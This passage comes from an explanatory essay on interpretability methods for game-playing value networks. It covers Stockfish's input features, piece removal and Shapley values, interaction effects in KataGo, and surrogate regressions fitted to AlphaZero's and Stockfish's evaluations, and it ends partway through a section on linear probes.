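The features for attacks on the enemy king could contribute almost nothing even if king safety is important to the value. The older features already pair every piece with the square of a king. An attack on the enemy king is also a check, and when a king is in check, Stockfish searches further instead of evaluating the position.

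Next, in April 2026, the contributor anematode (2026) added features for a pawn with another pawn directly in front of it, in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, introduced a wider set of "pawn-pair" features and dropped some redundant threat features. The Stockfish announcement reports a gain of up to 44 points for the entire release, with no separate figure for pawn pairs.

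A feature for a pair of pawns lets the first layer give the pair its own weight, just as Romstad's feature for doubled pawns let a weighted sum do.

For two years Stockfish also had a second, much smaller network, which replaced the handwritten evaluation in its last remaining use, scoring positions with a large material difference. The developers never gave this network threat inputs, and they removed it in May 2026. In *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, anematode (2026) describes a test game in which the engine apparently misjudged a fortress, a position where the side with less material has a defense that the opponent cannot break. The material difference was so large that the small network scored every position. A fortress is an extreme interaction because the arrangement of the pieces cancels the value of the extra material. We can't conclude from this game that threat inputs would have helped,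 because the small network also had far fewer units than the main one.

### People choose the relations, training sets the weights

People still decide which relations between pieces Stockfish's network receives directly as input. In Stockfish's training program, the user must name the feature set before training begins, and training then adjusts the weights, as Stockfish's *Features* explains. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) describes Stockfish's move to networks alone as "eliminating all human aspects" of evaluation, although the thesis is itself about designing better sets of input features by hand.

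Giving the network threats as inputs does not mean that it adds a threats term to its value. Stockfish's old "threats" term combined many kinds of attack into one contribution to the total, whereas each of the network's threat features represents one relation between two pieces on particular squares. The first layer adds the learned vectors of all the active features, and the small layers process the result. The bishop's attack on g2 might therefore matter a great deal when Black also has a queen nearby and hardly at all otherwise.

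The gain from threat inputs suggests that the earlier network missed useful information about attacks, even though the piece positions determine every attack. Its first layer could only add up contributions from king-and-piece pairs, and the small layers after it could recover only some of the remaining interactions. For a network this small, the choice of features affects which interactions it can represent well.

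Larger networks can learn to compute such relations. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer design that they built into Leela Chess Zero, where it added more than 100 Elo points and helped the engine beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The network represents each of the 64 squares by a vector of numbers and uses attention, an operation in which every square gathers information from all the others. How much one square takes from another depends on the contents of both squares and on a summary of the whole board. Distant pieces can therefore interact in the first layer, without the several convolutions that AlphaZero's network needs. In one of the paper's examples, a white rook on c1 attends to a pinned black knight on c5.

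This network also ends in weighted sums. Its value head averages the 64 vectors, computes 128 hidden units and combines them into three scores, one each for a win, a draw and a loss. The researchers found features for forks and pins in the network, although its input contains no list of attacks.

Stockfish's developers now train their network to reproduce the scores a Leela network gives to positions. Leela's networks take piece positions as input, not attacks. Stockfish's network is much smaller, and it reproduces the scores well enough to play better when people include some of the attacks in its input.

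## How much does one piece's worth depend on the others?

The layers of a value network can combine information about any pieces on the board, but the network's design does not determine how strongly they do so. One way to measure this is ablation, which means removing some pieces and seeing how the score changes. If a network were additive over the pieces, a knight on a given square would be worth the same whatever else was on the board.

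### Three measures

Chess players have long known that a piece's worth can depend on the others. In a 1999 article in the magazine *Chess Life*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated piece values from nearly 300,000 games between strong players, comparing their results with their ratings whenever one side had a particular surplus of material. He valued a single bishop at 3.25 pawns and added half a pawn for having both. Two bishops together are therefore worth 7.0 pawns, and the value of each depends on how the extra half pawn is assigned.

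A piece's removal value is the score with the piece minus the score without it, with all else unchanged. For either bishop it is 7.0 − 3.25 = 3.75. The two removal values add up to 7.5, more than the 7.0 the bishops are worth together, because removing either one loses the whole bonus.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games with several cooperating players. If pieces are added to the board one at a time, a piece's Shapley value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. The first bishop adds 3.25 and the second adds 3.75, so each has a Shapley value of 3.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score with all the pieces and the score without them, and here that difference is 7.0.

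The Harsanyi dividend belongs to a set of pieces. It is the part of the score that the whole set produces jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets already account for:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here v(T) is the score when only the pieces in T are present, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. For the two bishops, the dividend is 7.0 − 3.25 − 3.25 + 0 = 0.5.

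| | Each bishop | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Removal value | 3.75 | 7.5 |

The other two measures can be calculated from dividends. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, so each bishop gets 3.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The removal value gives each member the whole dividend, so each bishop gets 3.25 + 0.5 = 3.75. In an additive function, every dividend for a set of two or more pieces is zero, so the measures agree. *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025) therefore calls the Shapley value interesting only for non-additive games.

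With more pieces, the measures can differ in kind as well as in size. In the example position with Black's bishop on c6, say the score is 1 if White can mate on e8 and 0 if not, and Black's three kingside pawns count as a single piece. The rook and pawns then have a joint dividend of +1, and the rook, pawns and bishop together have a dividend of −1 because the bishop prevents the mate.

| | Removal value | Shapley value |
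|---|---|---|
| White's rook | 0 | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Black's pawns | 0 | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Black's bishop | −1 | −1/3 |

Removing the rook changes nothing, since there is no mate to lose. Its Shapley value is still positive because the average includes boards without the bishop, where the rook does add value.

Dividends are also negative when pieces duplicate each other's work. Kaufman explains the bishops' bonus by noting that two rooks can guard the same squares but two bishops on opposite colours cannot, so in theory one should penalise all other pairs instead of rewarding the bishops. He also suggests lowering a rook's value by an eighth of a pawn for each friendly pawn above five and raising it by the same amount for each one below, so a rook is worth about 4.6 with eight pawns and 5.4 with two.

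### Removal values from a bare network

Kaufman's figures describe games between people. Sobczyk (2021, *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*) added a display of removal values for Stockfish's network. The program takes a piece off the board, evaluates the position without any search, and puts the piece back.

In Sobczyk's example, a middlegame with 25 pieces including the kings, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's is worth 5.04. The network puts White ahead by 1.54 pawns. Counting Black's pieces as negative, the removal values add up to about 16.2 pawns, but they would add up to 1.54 if the network were additive over the pieces and scored two bare kings as level.

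Removing any piece lowers the count from 25 to 24, which makes the network use a different set of weights. That switch could cause part of this gap, but the two sets' evaluations of the full board differ by only 0.06 pawns, so it probably explains little.

This is a single position, chosen to illustrate a display, and others may be closer to additive. The gap also doesn't show whether the network adds up human terms, because Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, which is a sum of terms but not of separate piece values, would fail the same test.

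### Predicting a piece's value from the board

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) collected removal values on a much larger scale in *PAWN*. They had Stockfish 17 search positions from grandmaster games to depth 20, with and without each piece, which gave about 12 million values from more than 530,000 positions. They then trained small networks to predict these values.

A network that received only the piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 78 centipawns on average. Adding a layer or the squared coordinates changed the error by less than one centipawn. When Tang and colleagues added a 512-number summary of the whole board from another network, the error fell to 65. On a second dataset, from the games of former world champion Magnus Carlsen, it fell from 83 to 73.

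One example compares two positions with a black bishop on g7. Without the board summary, the bishop's predicted value is 539 centipawns in both. With the summary, it is 453 where a chain of white pawns blocks the bishop and 950 where the bishop takes part in an attack.

The drop from 78 to 65 shows that the rest of the board carries information about a piece's value, but doesn't measure how much of the value depends on the other pieces. The remaining error includes the effect of anything the summary leaves out, such as whose turn it is. The improvement also depends on how the networks are trained. With an earlier training method, the error fell from 133 to 124, a reduction of 7% instead of 16%.

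The values also come from an engine that searches, so they reflect its search as well as its network. With Black's bishop on b7, for example, a one-move search finds the mate on e8 that Shannon's formula misses. Removal values from a searching engine would therefore contain interactions between pieces even if the engine's evaluation were a plain weighted sum.

### Shapley values for chess pieces

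The same caution applies to *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025), which takes a method that others had applied to evaluation terms and applies it to single pieces. Stockfish 17.1 searched each altered board for a tenth of a second, and Spinnato converted its scores into White's probability of winning. The kings always stay on the board. A position with only the kings is a draw, which counts as 0.5, and the Shapley values of the other pieces add up to the difference between that and the full position's score.

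The number of boards doubles with each additional piece, so 14 pieces give 16,384. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about that number and sampled at most 10,000 boards per position.

In one position, a white rook that is free to move has a Shapley value of 0.56, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes only 0.32 to Black's side. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it stops White from giving mate on several of the altered boards. These results fit what a chess teacher might say, but Spinnato selected the positions to illustrate familiar themes, so they do not show how often the method gives sensible answers.

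Spinnato also warns against reading a piece's Shapley value as the change that would follow from removing that piece. The f4 pawn's value, for instance, comes partly from boards where many other pieces are missing.

### Interactions that come from the output scale

Spinnato used winning probabilities because engines represent forced mates by arbitrarily large numbers of centipawns. But the conversion, like the earlier one from pawns to expected results, creates interactions of its own. The formula comes from the chess site Lichess, whose page *Lichess Accuracy metric* gives it in an equivalent form:

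win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

Suppose White has two advantages of 300 centipawns each, and they simply add up.

| | Centipawns | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 0 | 0.500 |
| One advantage | 300 | 0.751 |
| Both advantages | 600 | 0.901 |
| Dividend of the pair | 0 | −0.10 |

The dividend in the last column is 0.901 − 0.751 − 0.751 + 0.500 = −0.101. It is negative because the first advantage raises White's chances by 25 percentage points and the second adds only 15. If White starts 600 centipawns behind, the dividend of the same two advantages is +0.10, because the second raises White's chances more than the first.

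Converting centipawns to win probability can even reverse the sign of an interaction. Starting from a level position, one bishop worth 325 centipawns raises White's win probability from 0.5 to 0.768, and two worth 700 together raise it to 0.929. The pair's dividend is +50 centipawns but about −0.11 in win probability, where the bishops look redundant. A claim that two pieces reinforce each other is therefore incomplete without the scale.

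An interaction that comes only from this curve is what Berrington de González and Cox call removable, because converting the win probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), undoes the curve exactly. The result is the centipawn score multiplied by 0.00368.

Tang and colleagues found median removal values, in pawns, of 3.29 for a knight and 3.54 for a bishop, close to the usual figures. But a rook comes out at 3.77 and a queen at 5.14, compared with Kaufman's 5 and 9.75. They think the scale also explains these low rook and queen values. They suggest that Stockfish's score now follows the probability of winning, so once a player has lost a knight or bishop, losing more material changes the score less and less.

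That can only be part of the explanation. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a score of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning. This sets the unit of the score, and changing the unit alone would shrink every piece's value in the same proportion. For the queen's value to shrink more than the knight's, the engine's score must also rise more slowly as the advantage grows. Tang and colleagues did not test this separately.

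### Interactions between stones in Go

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) calculated dividends directly from a value network. They studied KataGo, an open-source Go program that had beaten top human players, and used the log-odds of a win for White as the score. In each position they chose ten stones, five of each colour, and left the others in place. Keeping or removing each of the ten gives 1,024 possible boards.

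Ten stones have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own dividend. Together with the score of the board without the ten stones, these dividends reproduce the network's output on all 1,024 boards exactly. This is true of any function, so we learn about this network in particular by counting how many of the dividends are large.

A dividend works like a logical AND, because it contributes to the score only when every stone in its set is present. Zhou and colleagues added OR interactions, which contribute when at least one stone in the set is present. Suppose White gains one point if any of the ten stones is on the board. Describing this takes all 1,023 AND interactions, each equal to +1 or −1, but only one OR interaction. As with additivity, whether a network has few or many interactions depends on the building blocks allowed.

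For each board, an optimisation procedure split the network's output into an AND part and an OR part to minimise the total size of the interactions. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible. With a later version of the method, more than 90% were small across 50 positions. Zhou and colleagues usually kept 100 to 250 interactions per position, roughly 5 to 12% of the 2,046 possible.

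They also compared the sum of the interactions with the network's output on all the altered boards. Their plot shows a close match, but they report no overall error. Their stated formula for the approximation includes every interaction. If the plot uses that formula, the match follows mostly from the algebra and doesn't show how well the 100 to 250 largest interactions approximate the output on their own.

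The method itself produces some of the sparsity, because it looks for a division with small interactions and may change each output by up to 0.38 in log-odds to allow for noise. In an even position, a change that large could raise the chance of winning from 50% to 59%. Some allowance makes sense because the dividend of ten stones adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors typically combine into one 32 times larger than the error in a single output. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) also warns that a little noise can greatly affect interactions between many inputs.

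*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports similar sparsity in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes, and the level of sparsity hardly changes with model size. The Go result therefore looks like one case of a general pattern that appears under this kind of analysis, and we learn little from it about Go in particular.

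### Saturation

At first, most of the large interactions in the Go study involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to saturation: the average score levels off as the difference between the numbers of white and black stones grows. When a score levels off, advantages that would otherwise simply add together appear as interactions, as they also do under the win-probability curve. But their score was already in log-odds, which undo that curve, so the flattening must come from the network itself. They attribute it to the network's training data, since real games almost always have similar numbers of stones of each colour.

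The appendix approximates the flattening with a quadratic curve, which cannot produce interactions among more than two stones. For example, if one, two and three advantages score 1, 4 and 9, the three-way dividend is 9 − 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 0. If the score instead levels off after the first advantage, giving 1, 1 and 1, the dividend is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. Saturation can therefore create interactions among many stones, but only if the curve bends more sharply than a quadratic can.

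Zhou and colleagues corrected for imbalances in stone count by subtracting a learned amount for each difference, and the interactions among many stones became much weaker. Some of the apparent complexity was therefore a response to these imbalances rather than to particular shapes.

### Groups of stones that puzzled professionals

Even 100 interactions are too many for a person to study, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that appear together in many of them. A group's score is the sum of all the interactions that contain the whole group, each multiplied by the fraction of its stones that are in the group. For example, a group of three stones gets half of any six-stone interaction that contains it. Positive scores favour White. The researchers marked 50 groups with guidance from professional Go players, who were also co-authors.

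Some scores matched the professionals' judgement. In one game, adding a white stone to a group lowered the group's score, and the players also thought the stone achieved little. Other scores puzzled them. In another game, three stones scored +1.34 when grouped with one fourth stone and −1.71 when grouped with a different one. Elsewhere, the players valued a black stone that was rated as a poor move by the scores.

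Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but they did not test this, for example by playing the positions out. A surprising score could also come from how the method divides the output into AND and OR parts. A group's score also leaves out every interaction that includes only some of its stones, so it does not measure the effect of putting the group on the board.

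### Boards the network never saw

All these measures rely on altered boards, and training may never have corrected the network's output on boards like them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) illustrates the problem with an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many blacked-out pixels as dogs. If researchers black out parts of a dog picture to compute Shapley values, the values partly reflect this tendency.

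*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tested the method on 10,000 artificial data points for which the correct explanation was known. A quarter of the explanations based on unrealistic inputs were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong when it had more.

Someone can also exploit the problem. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier experiments on models that based their predictions entirely on sensitive features such as race. The experimenters changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and the Shapley values then gave those features no weight.

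A likely case is Black's pawn on h4 in Sobczyk's chess position, which has a removal value of 1.17 pawns in White's favour, as if Black would be better off without it. The pawn stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, and it is Black's turn. Without the pawn, Black could capture the king, so the network is evaluating a position that could never arise in a legal game.

Removing a piece can make a chess position illegal. Tang and colleagues leave out such positions and lose about 1% of their values through these omissions and some engine failures. Spinnato gives the move to the other side and, if the position is still illegal, scores it as a draw. Switching the move or scoring a draw can change the result for reasons unrelated to the missing piece.

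Legality is less of a problem in Go. A group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point, and removing stones only creates more empty points, so the altered boards are legal. They can still be far more lopsided than boards in real games, as the saturation effect shows.

How serious the objection is depends on the claim. Any board can be used to show that a network is not additive as a mathematical function, but showing that pieces interact in the positions that arise when it plays requires altered boards that resemble those positions. The objection applies less to removal values than to the other measures, because each removal value needs only a single board with one piece missing, and a capture often leaves a similar board. Shapley values also use boards with most of the pieces missing.

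Spinnato defends removing a piece to measure its worth by pointing out that chess teachers have long told players to imagine the board without a certain piece. This shows that the exercise makes sense to people, but not that an engine's evaluation of the board without the piece is reliable.

Another reply is to change what "removing" a feature means. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common choices: replace the feature with a fixed reference value, average over its values across all the data, or average over its values in data that match the remaining features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* recommends the last, which uses only realistic inputs.

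In chess, however, players usually exchange queens, so in most real positions where White has no queen, Black has none either. Averaging over those positions would make White's queen look almost worthless, because it would mostly measure the effect of losing both queens. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that still removes features directly but restricts the calculation to inputs that resemble the data. Applied to chess, it would keep a middlegame with one knight missing and discard a board on which Black could capture White's king.

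## How well does a weighted sum of engine terms reproduce a network's value?

A network's value could still be close to a weighted sum of terms such as material, mobility and king safety, even if pieces interact strongly in its evaluation. Researchers can check this with a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network's output. They calculate the terms for many positions with an engine's code, run the same positions through the network, and find the weights that bring the sum closest to the network's value.

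The weights describe the sum fitted to the network, but they don't show how closely that sum matches the network's value. Researchers call this closeness fidelity and often measure it with r². A network always gives the same output for the same input, so random noise cannot explain a poor match. If r² is below 1, either the terms leave out something that affects the network's value, or the network combines them in some way other than a weighted sum.

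### AlphaZero's value from Stockfish's terms

McGrath and colleagues fitted this surrogate to AlphaZero's network:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the terms, the w's their weights and b a constant. AlphaZero's value head also ends in a tanh, so the surrogate is additive before the tanh is applied, and interactions that come only from squeezing the value between −1 and 1 do not worsen its fit. As with their probes, they fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 more. They repeated the fit for versions of the network saved at different points in a million-step training run.

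McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights by minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and the network's value v. They chose this over the squared difference, which gives large misses more influence, because the squared version "systematically underestimated piece weights". If the formula matched the network exactly, both versions would find the same weights, so the discrepancy is a sign of imperfect fit. They don't say what standard they used to judge the weights too low. If it was the textbook piece values, the choice of loss accounts for some of the agreement with the textbook.

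The first regression used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one of these differed. After 128,000 training steps, the weights came close to the usual piece values, which the forum post *asot natural abstractions and alphazero* gives as 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn.

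The second regression used six terms from Stockfish 8, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues repeated the regression for three training runs and added confidence intervals. The two versions give somewhat different accounts of the order in which the weights emerged.

| Term | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
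| Material | First to gain weight, at 16,000 steps | Clearly above zero by 2,000 steps |
| Space | Low weight, late in training | Distinguishable from zero by 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Gain weight from 32,000 steps | Distinguishable from zero after 8,000 steps, much larger from 32,000 |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Tiny weight at 32,000 steps, soon back to about zero |

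The two accounts of space may be compatible, since a weight can be reliably different from zero and still be small.

Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of the network and found a similar order. The version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This supports the order of learning but has no bearing on additivity, because a network could learn king safety late and then combine it with everything it had learned before.

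### Weights without a measure of fit

Neither the main text of the 2021 version nor the 2022 article gives an r² or an average error for these two regressions. McGrath and colleagues do report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score, but that figure is for a probe, which works in the opposite direction by predicting the score from the network's activations.

A regression produces weights for any function, so the weights can't show that a network's value is additive without a measure of fit. For example, suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the network's value is the product a × b. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error is then 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25.

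| a | b | Network's value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Neither term is worth anything without the other, yet the weighted sum gives each a weight of half a point. Its r² is 0.67, so even a fairly good fit doesn't rule out a function that consists entirely of an interaction.

A weighted sum can fit poorly even when its weights are estimated precisely. In an ordinary regression on 100,000 positions, a term that explains only 0.1% of the variance typically gets a weight about ten standard errors from zero.

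### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

The piece-count regression followed earlier work by Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, who wanted to give players a guide to new variants of chess. They trained AlphaZero separately on each set of rules, had it play 10,000 games against itself at about a second per move, and fitted the same kind of formula to piece counts. These are some of the resulting values, in pawns:

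| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The pattern is plausible because pawns are worth more when they are more mobile, so every other piece is worth fewer of them. When pawns could move sideways, AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for about two pawns, as the values would suggest. The weights can therefore be informative about what pieces are worth on average, even if the formula predicts single positions poorly.

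But these values do not describe the value network. Tang and colleagues write that they come from AlphaZero's predicted outcomes, whereas Tomašev and colleagues fitted the formula to the actual results of the games, which depend on the search and on everything that happened after the position. Tomašev and colleagues report no measure of fit for the piece values either, and warn against treating them as a gold standard.

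### Stockfish's network and its old evaluation

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) reported how well a weighted sum fits. They used Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both the network and the handwritten evaluation. They sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero and calculated the 13 handwritten terms and both evaluations for each, without any search. They then fitted a weighted sum of the terms to the network's score by least squares.

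They write that this sum explains less than 50% of the variation in the network's scores, but another of their results implies that it explains about 75%. They used Shapley values to divide r² among the terms, so the shares should add up to the r² of the full fit. The shares add up to 0.749 for the network. They add up to 1.000 for the handwritten evaluation, as expected, because it is a sum of these same terms.

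The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the two figures may come from different fits. The surrogate's typical error would be half the typical spread of the network's scores with an r² of 0.75, and about 70% with an r² of 0.5. The regression had already chosen the best weights, so in either case any weighted sum of Stockfish's terms misses a large part of the network's evaluation.

The table lists the network's six largest shares. The last column divides them by 0.749 to show how the explained part of the network's variance breaks down.

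| Term | Handwritten evaluation | Network | Network, as share of explained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.55 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.25 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.03 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| Seven other terms | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.02 |

Material makes up 55% of what the terms explain in the network and 57% of what they explain in the handwritten evaluation (last column). This suggests that material's smaller share in the network mostly reflects the poorer overall fit, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material. The difference in king safety is too large for the poorer fit to explain.

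The large share attributed to "winnable" is also hard to interpret. This adjustment depends on which side is ahead in the running total, so it already combines information from the other terms. Some of its share may reflect which side the old evaluation favours. A weighted sum that includes "winnable" is additive in the 13 terms only because "winnable" itself contains an interaction.

Pálsson and Björnsson argue that the network has found a better way to evaluate king safety. They inspected positions where the two evaluations clearly favored opposite sides, and found that the handwritten evaluation often overestimated an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen. Their explanation is plausible, but king safety could also get a small share if the network used something close to Stockfish's term mainly in combination with others, and a weighted sum cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

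They also fitted piece counts alone. Both evaluations gave values close to the textbook ones, with the network's slightly lower. Squared error again gave lower piece values than absolute error, though only slightly. In both evaluations, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on. A single weight for the rook therefore averages over phases in which its value differs, and that difference is an interaction between the number of rooks and the phase.

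### When weights mislead

Even in a good fit, a term's weight can be a poor guide to its effect, partly because terms can be correlated. Mobility and space, for example, both measure how freely a side can move its pieces. Suppose, as an extreme case, that their correlation were 0.98 and a network used only mobility. Moving half of mobility's weight to space would change the predictions by only 1% of their variance. Small changes in the sample or the fitting method could then produce very different weights with almost the same fit.

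Correlation between terms can also produce a negative weight for a term that does no harm. Imagine that a network's value is x, that y is Stockfish's imbalance term, and that Stockfish's material term happens to equal x + 0.2y. Then

x = material − 0.2 × imbalance

The weighted sum is exact, and imbalance has a negative weight only because it corrects the material term. The small negative weight that McGrath and colleagues found in 2021 could have arisen in the same way, so it is not evidence that AlphaZero's network assigns a lower value to having two bishops. In a separate fit, Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's network assigns a higher value to having the bishop pair, other things being equal. They left material and imbalance out of that fit because these terms overlap with the piece counts and the bishop pair.

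The weight of a term also depends on what people include in it. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess engine with a learned evaluation, treats the bishop pair and other synergies between pieces as part of Stockfish's material term. McGrath and colleagues list imbalance as a separate term, so "the weight of material" would mean something different under each scheme.

The regression on AlphaZero's value included no term for passed pawns, which have the third-largest share in Stockfish's network. If passed pawns affect AlphaZero's value and tend to occur together with a material advantage, the weight for material includes some of their effect.

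A second reason is that a term's effect can change sign. In Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, the bonus for a knight on some outposts is negative in the middlegame and positive in the endgame. If these effects cancelled out across the sample, the fitted weight for the outpost would be close to zero, even though the outpost changes the score in individual positions. With more endgames in the sample, the weight would become positive. The white pawn on f4 that Spinnato found to help Black is a similar case, because a regression on piece counts would give it the same positive weight as White's other pawns.

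Per-position explanations such as Spinnato's avoid averaging over different positions, but they can't replace a test of how well a weighted sum fits the network. Shapley values add up to the score in every position, whatever the function, because the method calculates a new set for each position. A weighted-sum surrogate has to use the same weights everywhere, so it can fail to match the network's scores.

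### Splitting the variance into three parts

The missing comparison is between a weighted sum of the terms and a model that can combine the same terms in any way. Let c stand for all the terms of a position together, and let m(c) be the average of the network's value over all positions with those terms. In squared error, no model that receives only the terms can predict the value better than m(c). The variance of the network's value then splits exactly:

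total variance = additive part + interaction part + missed part

The additive part is the variance explained by the best function of the form f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + …, where each f can be a curve. The interaction part is the further variance that m(c) explains. The missed part is the variation among positions with the same term values, which no function of these terms can explain.

Statisticians call this kind of split functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. It can also divide the interaction part among pairs of terms, groups of three and so on. When terms are correlated, that finer division depends on further conventions, but the three parts above remain well defined for a given set of positions.

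In practice, few positions share exactly the same 13 terms, so researchers would have to estimate the parts by fitting a series of models to the same data:

1. A weighted sum of the terms.
2. A sum of curves, one for each term. Without this step, a bend in a single term, such as the diminishing value of extra knight moves, would look like an interaction.
3. The same sum with functions of two terms added. Products are the simplest choice, and two-dimensional tables are more general. Thirteen terms give 78 pairs. Each function of a pair can be drawn as a chart, so people can still read the model.
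4. A flexible model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, that receives only the terms.

The r² of the second model estimates the additive part. The gain in r² from the second model to the fourth estimates the interaction part, and the missed part is what the fourth model leaves unexplained. The third model shows how much of the interaction involves only pairs of terms, as in the evaluations Hyatt called second-order.

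The figures below are invented. They show two networks for which a weighted sum fits equally well.

| r² on new positions (invented) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of curves | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Flexible model | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **Additive part** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Interaction part** | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| **Missed part** | 0.40 | 0.10 |

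For network A, the effects of the terms are nearly additive, but the terms leave out much of what determines the value, so researchers should look for new ones. For network B, the existing terms cover most of what determines the value, but the effect of each depends heavily on the others. The result for Stockfish's network fits either pattern because it corresponds only to the first row.

Researchers who explain networks through concepts call a set of concepts complete if it is enough to recover the network's output. The flexible model's r² measures this completeness, and it is 0.60 for network A and 0.90 for network B. A high r² wouldn't show that the network calculates the terms internally. The exact values of the thirteen terms may almost identify a position, and a flexible model could use them to infer facts about the board that no term was meant to describe.

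A large additive part doesn't mean that the network adds. In the example where the value was a × b, the network only multiplies, but the additive part is two-thirds of the variance and the interaction part is one-third. A very small interaction part is more informative, because it means that some sum reproduces almost everything the terms can predict in the positions tested. However, if two terms nearly always rise and fall together in the sample, the test may miss an interaction between them.

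### Running the test

The flexible model has to be tested on positions from games it wasn't trained on, because its training error can overstate how much it helps. When Tang and colleagues predicted the values of single pieces, their first way of dividing the data put many of the same positions in both the training and test sets, so they switched to dividing it by game. Even then, adding the board summary reduced the error by about 25 centipawns on the training positions but by only 12.5 on new ones.

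A flexible model that learns too little causes the opposite error. It makes the interaction part look too small and the missed part too large. Researchers can check for this by adding training positions until r² stops rising, which is easy because the network can score as many positions as they like.

Researchers should also run the test separately on quiet positions. Stockfish's handwritten terms leave unfinished exchanges for the search to resolve, while McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's network recognised forks, mating attacks and coming promotions that the old evaluation missed. If the weighted sum missed much less of the network's value in quiet positions, short-term tactics would explain much of what it misses overall.

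Stockfish's handwritten evaluation is a useful check on the procedure. Pálsson and Björnsson's shares for it add up to 1, so a weighted sum of its 13 terms accounts for the whole evaluation, with no interaction part. If the inputs were instead the quantities used to calculate king danger, the procedure should detect the products and squared terms in the developers' code.

Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Pálsson and Björnsson went beyond the weighted sum, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full comparison on a game network. The comparison would need little new material for Stockfish, since version 14.1 is open source and calculates both the terms and the network's score.

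The test would still depend on an old engine's definitions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network's layers, also uses Stockfish 8's terms and notes that no newer interpretable evaluation exists. It argues that the old engine's playing strength doesn't matter when the terms are used only as interpretable functions of the position. That is reasonable for testing whether a network's output varies with a particular formula. The definitions matter more when interpreting the part of the network's value that the weighted sum misses. If Stockfish's formula captures only some of what players mean by king safety, that part can include the rest, even if the network evaluates king safety well.

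## Does a probe for one term assume that the network adds terms together?

The regressions on AlphaZero and Stockfish predicted a network's value from a set of terms. A linear probe instead predicts a single term c from a layer's activations z₁, z₂ and so on:

c ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

This formula includes neither the network's value nor any other term, so fitting a probe for king safety assumes nothing about how the network combines king safety with mobility. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the network adds its terms together.

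### A network that multiplies

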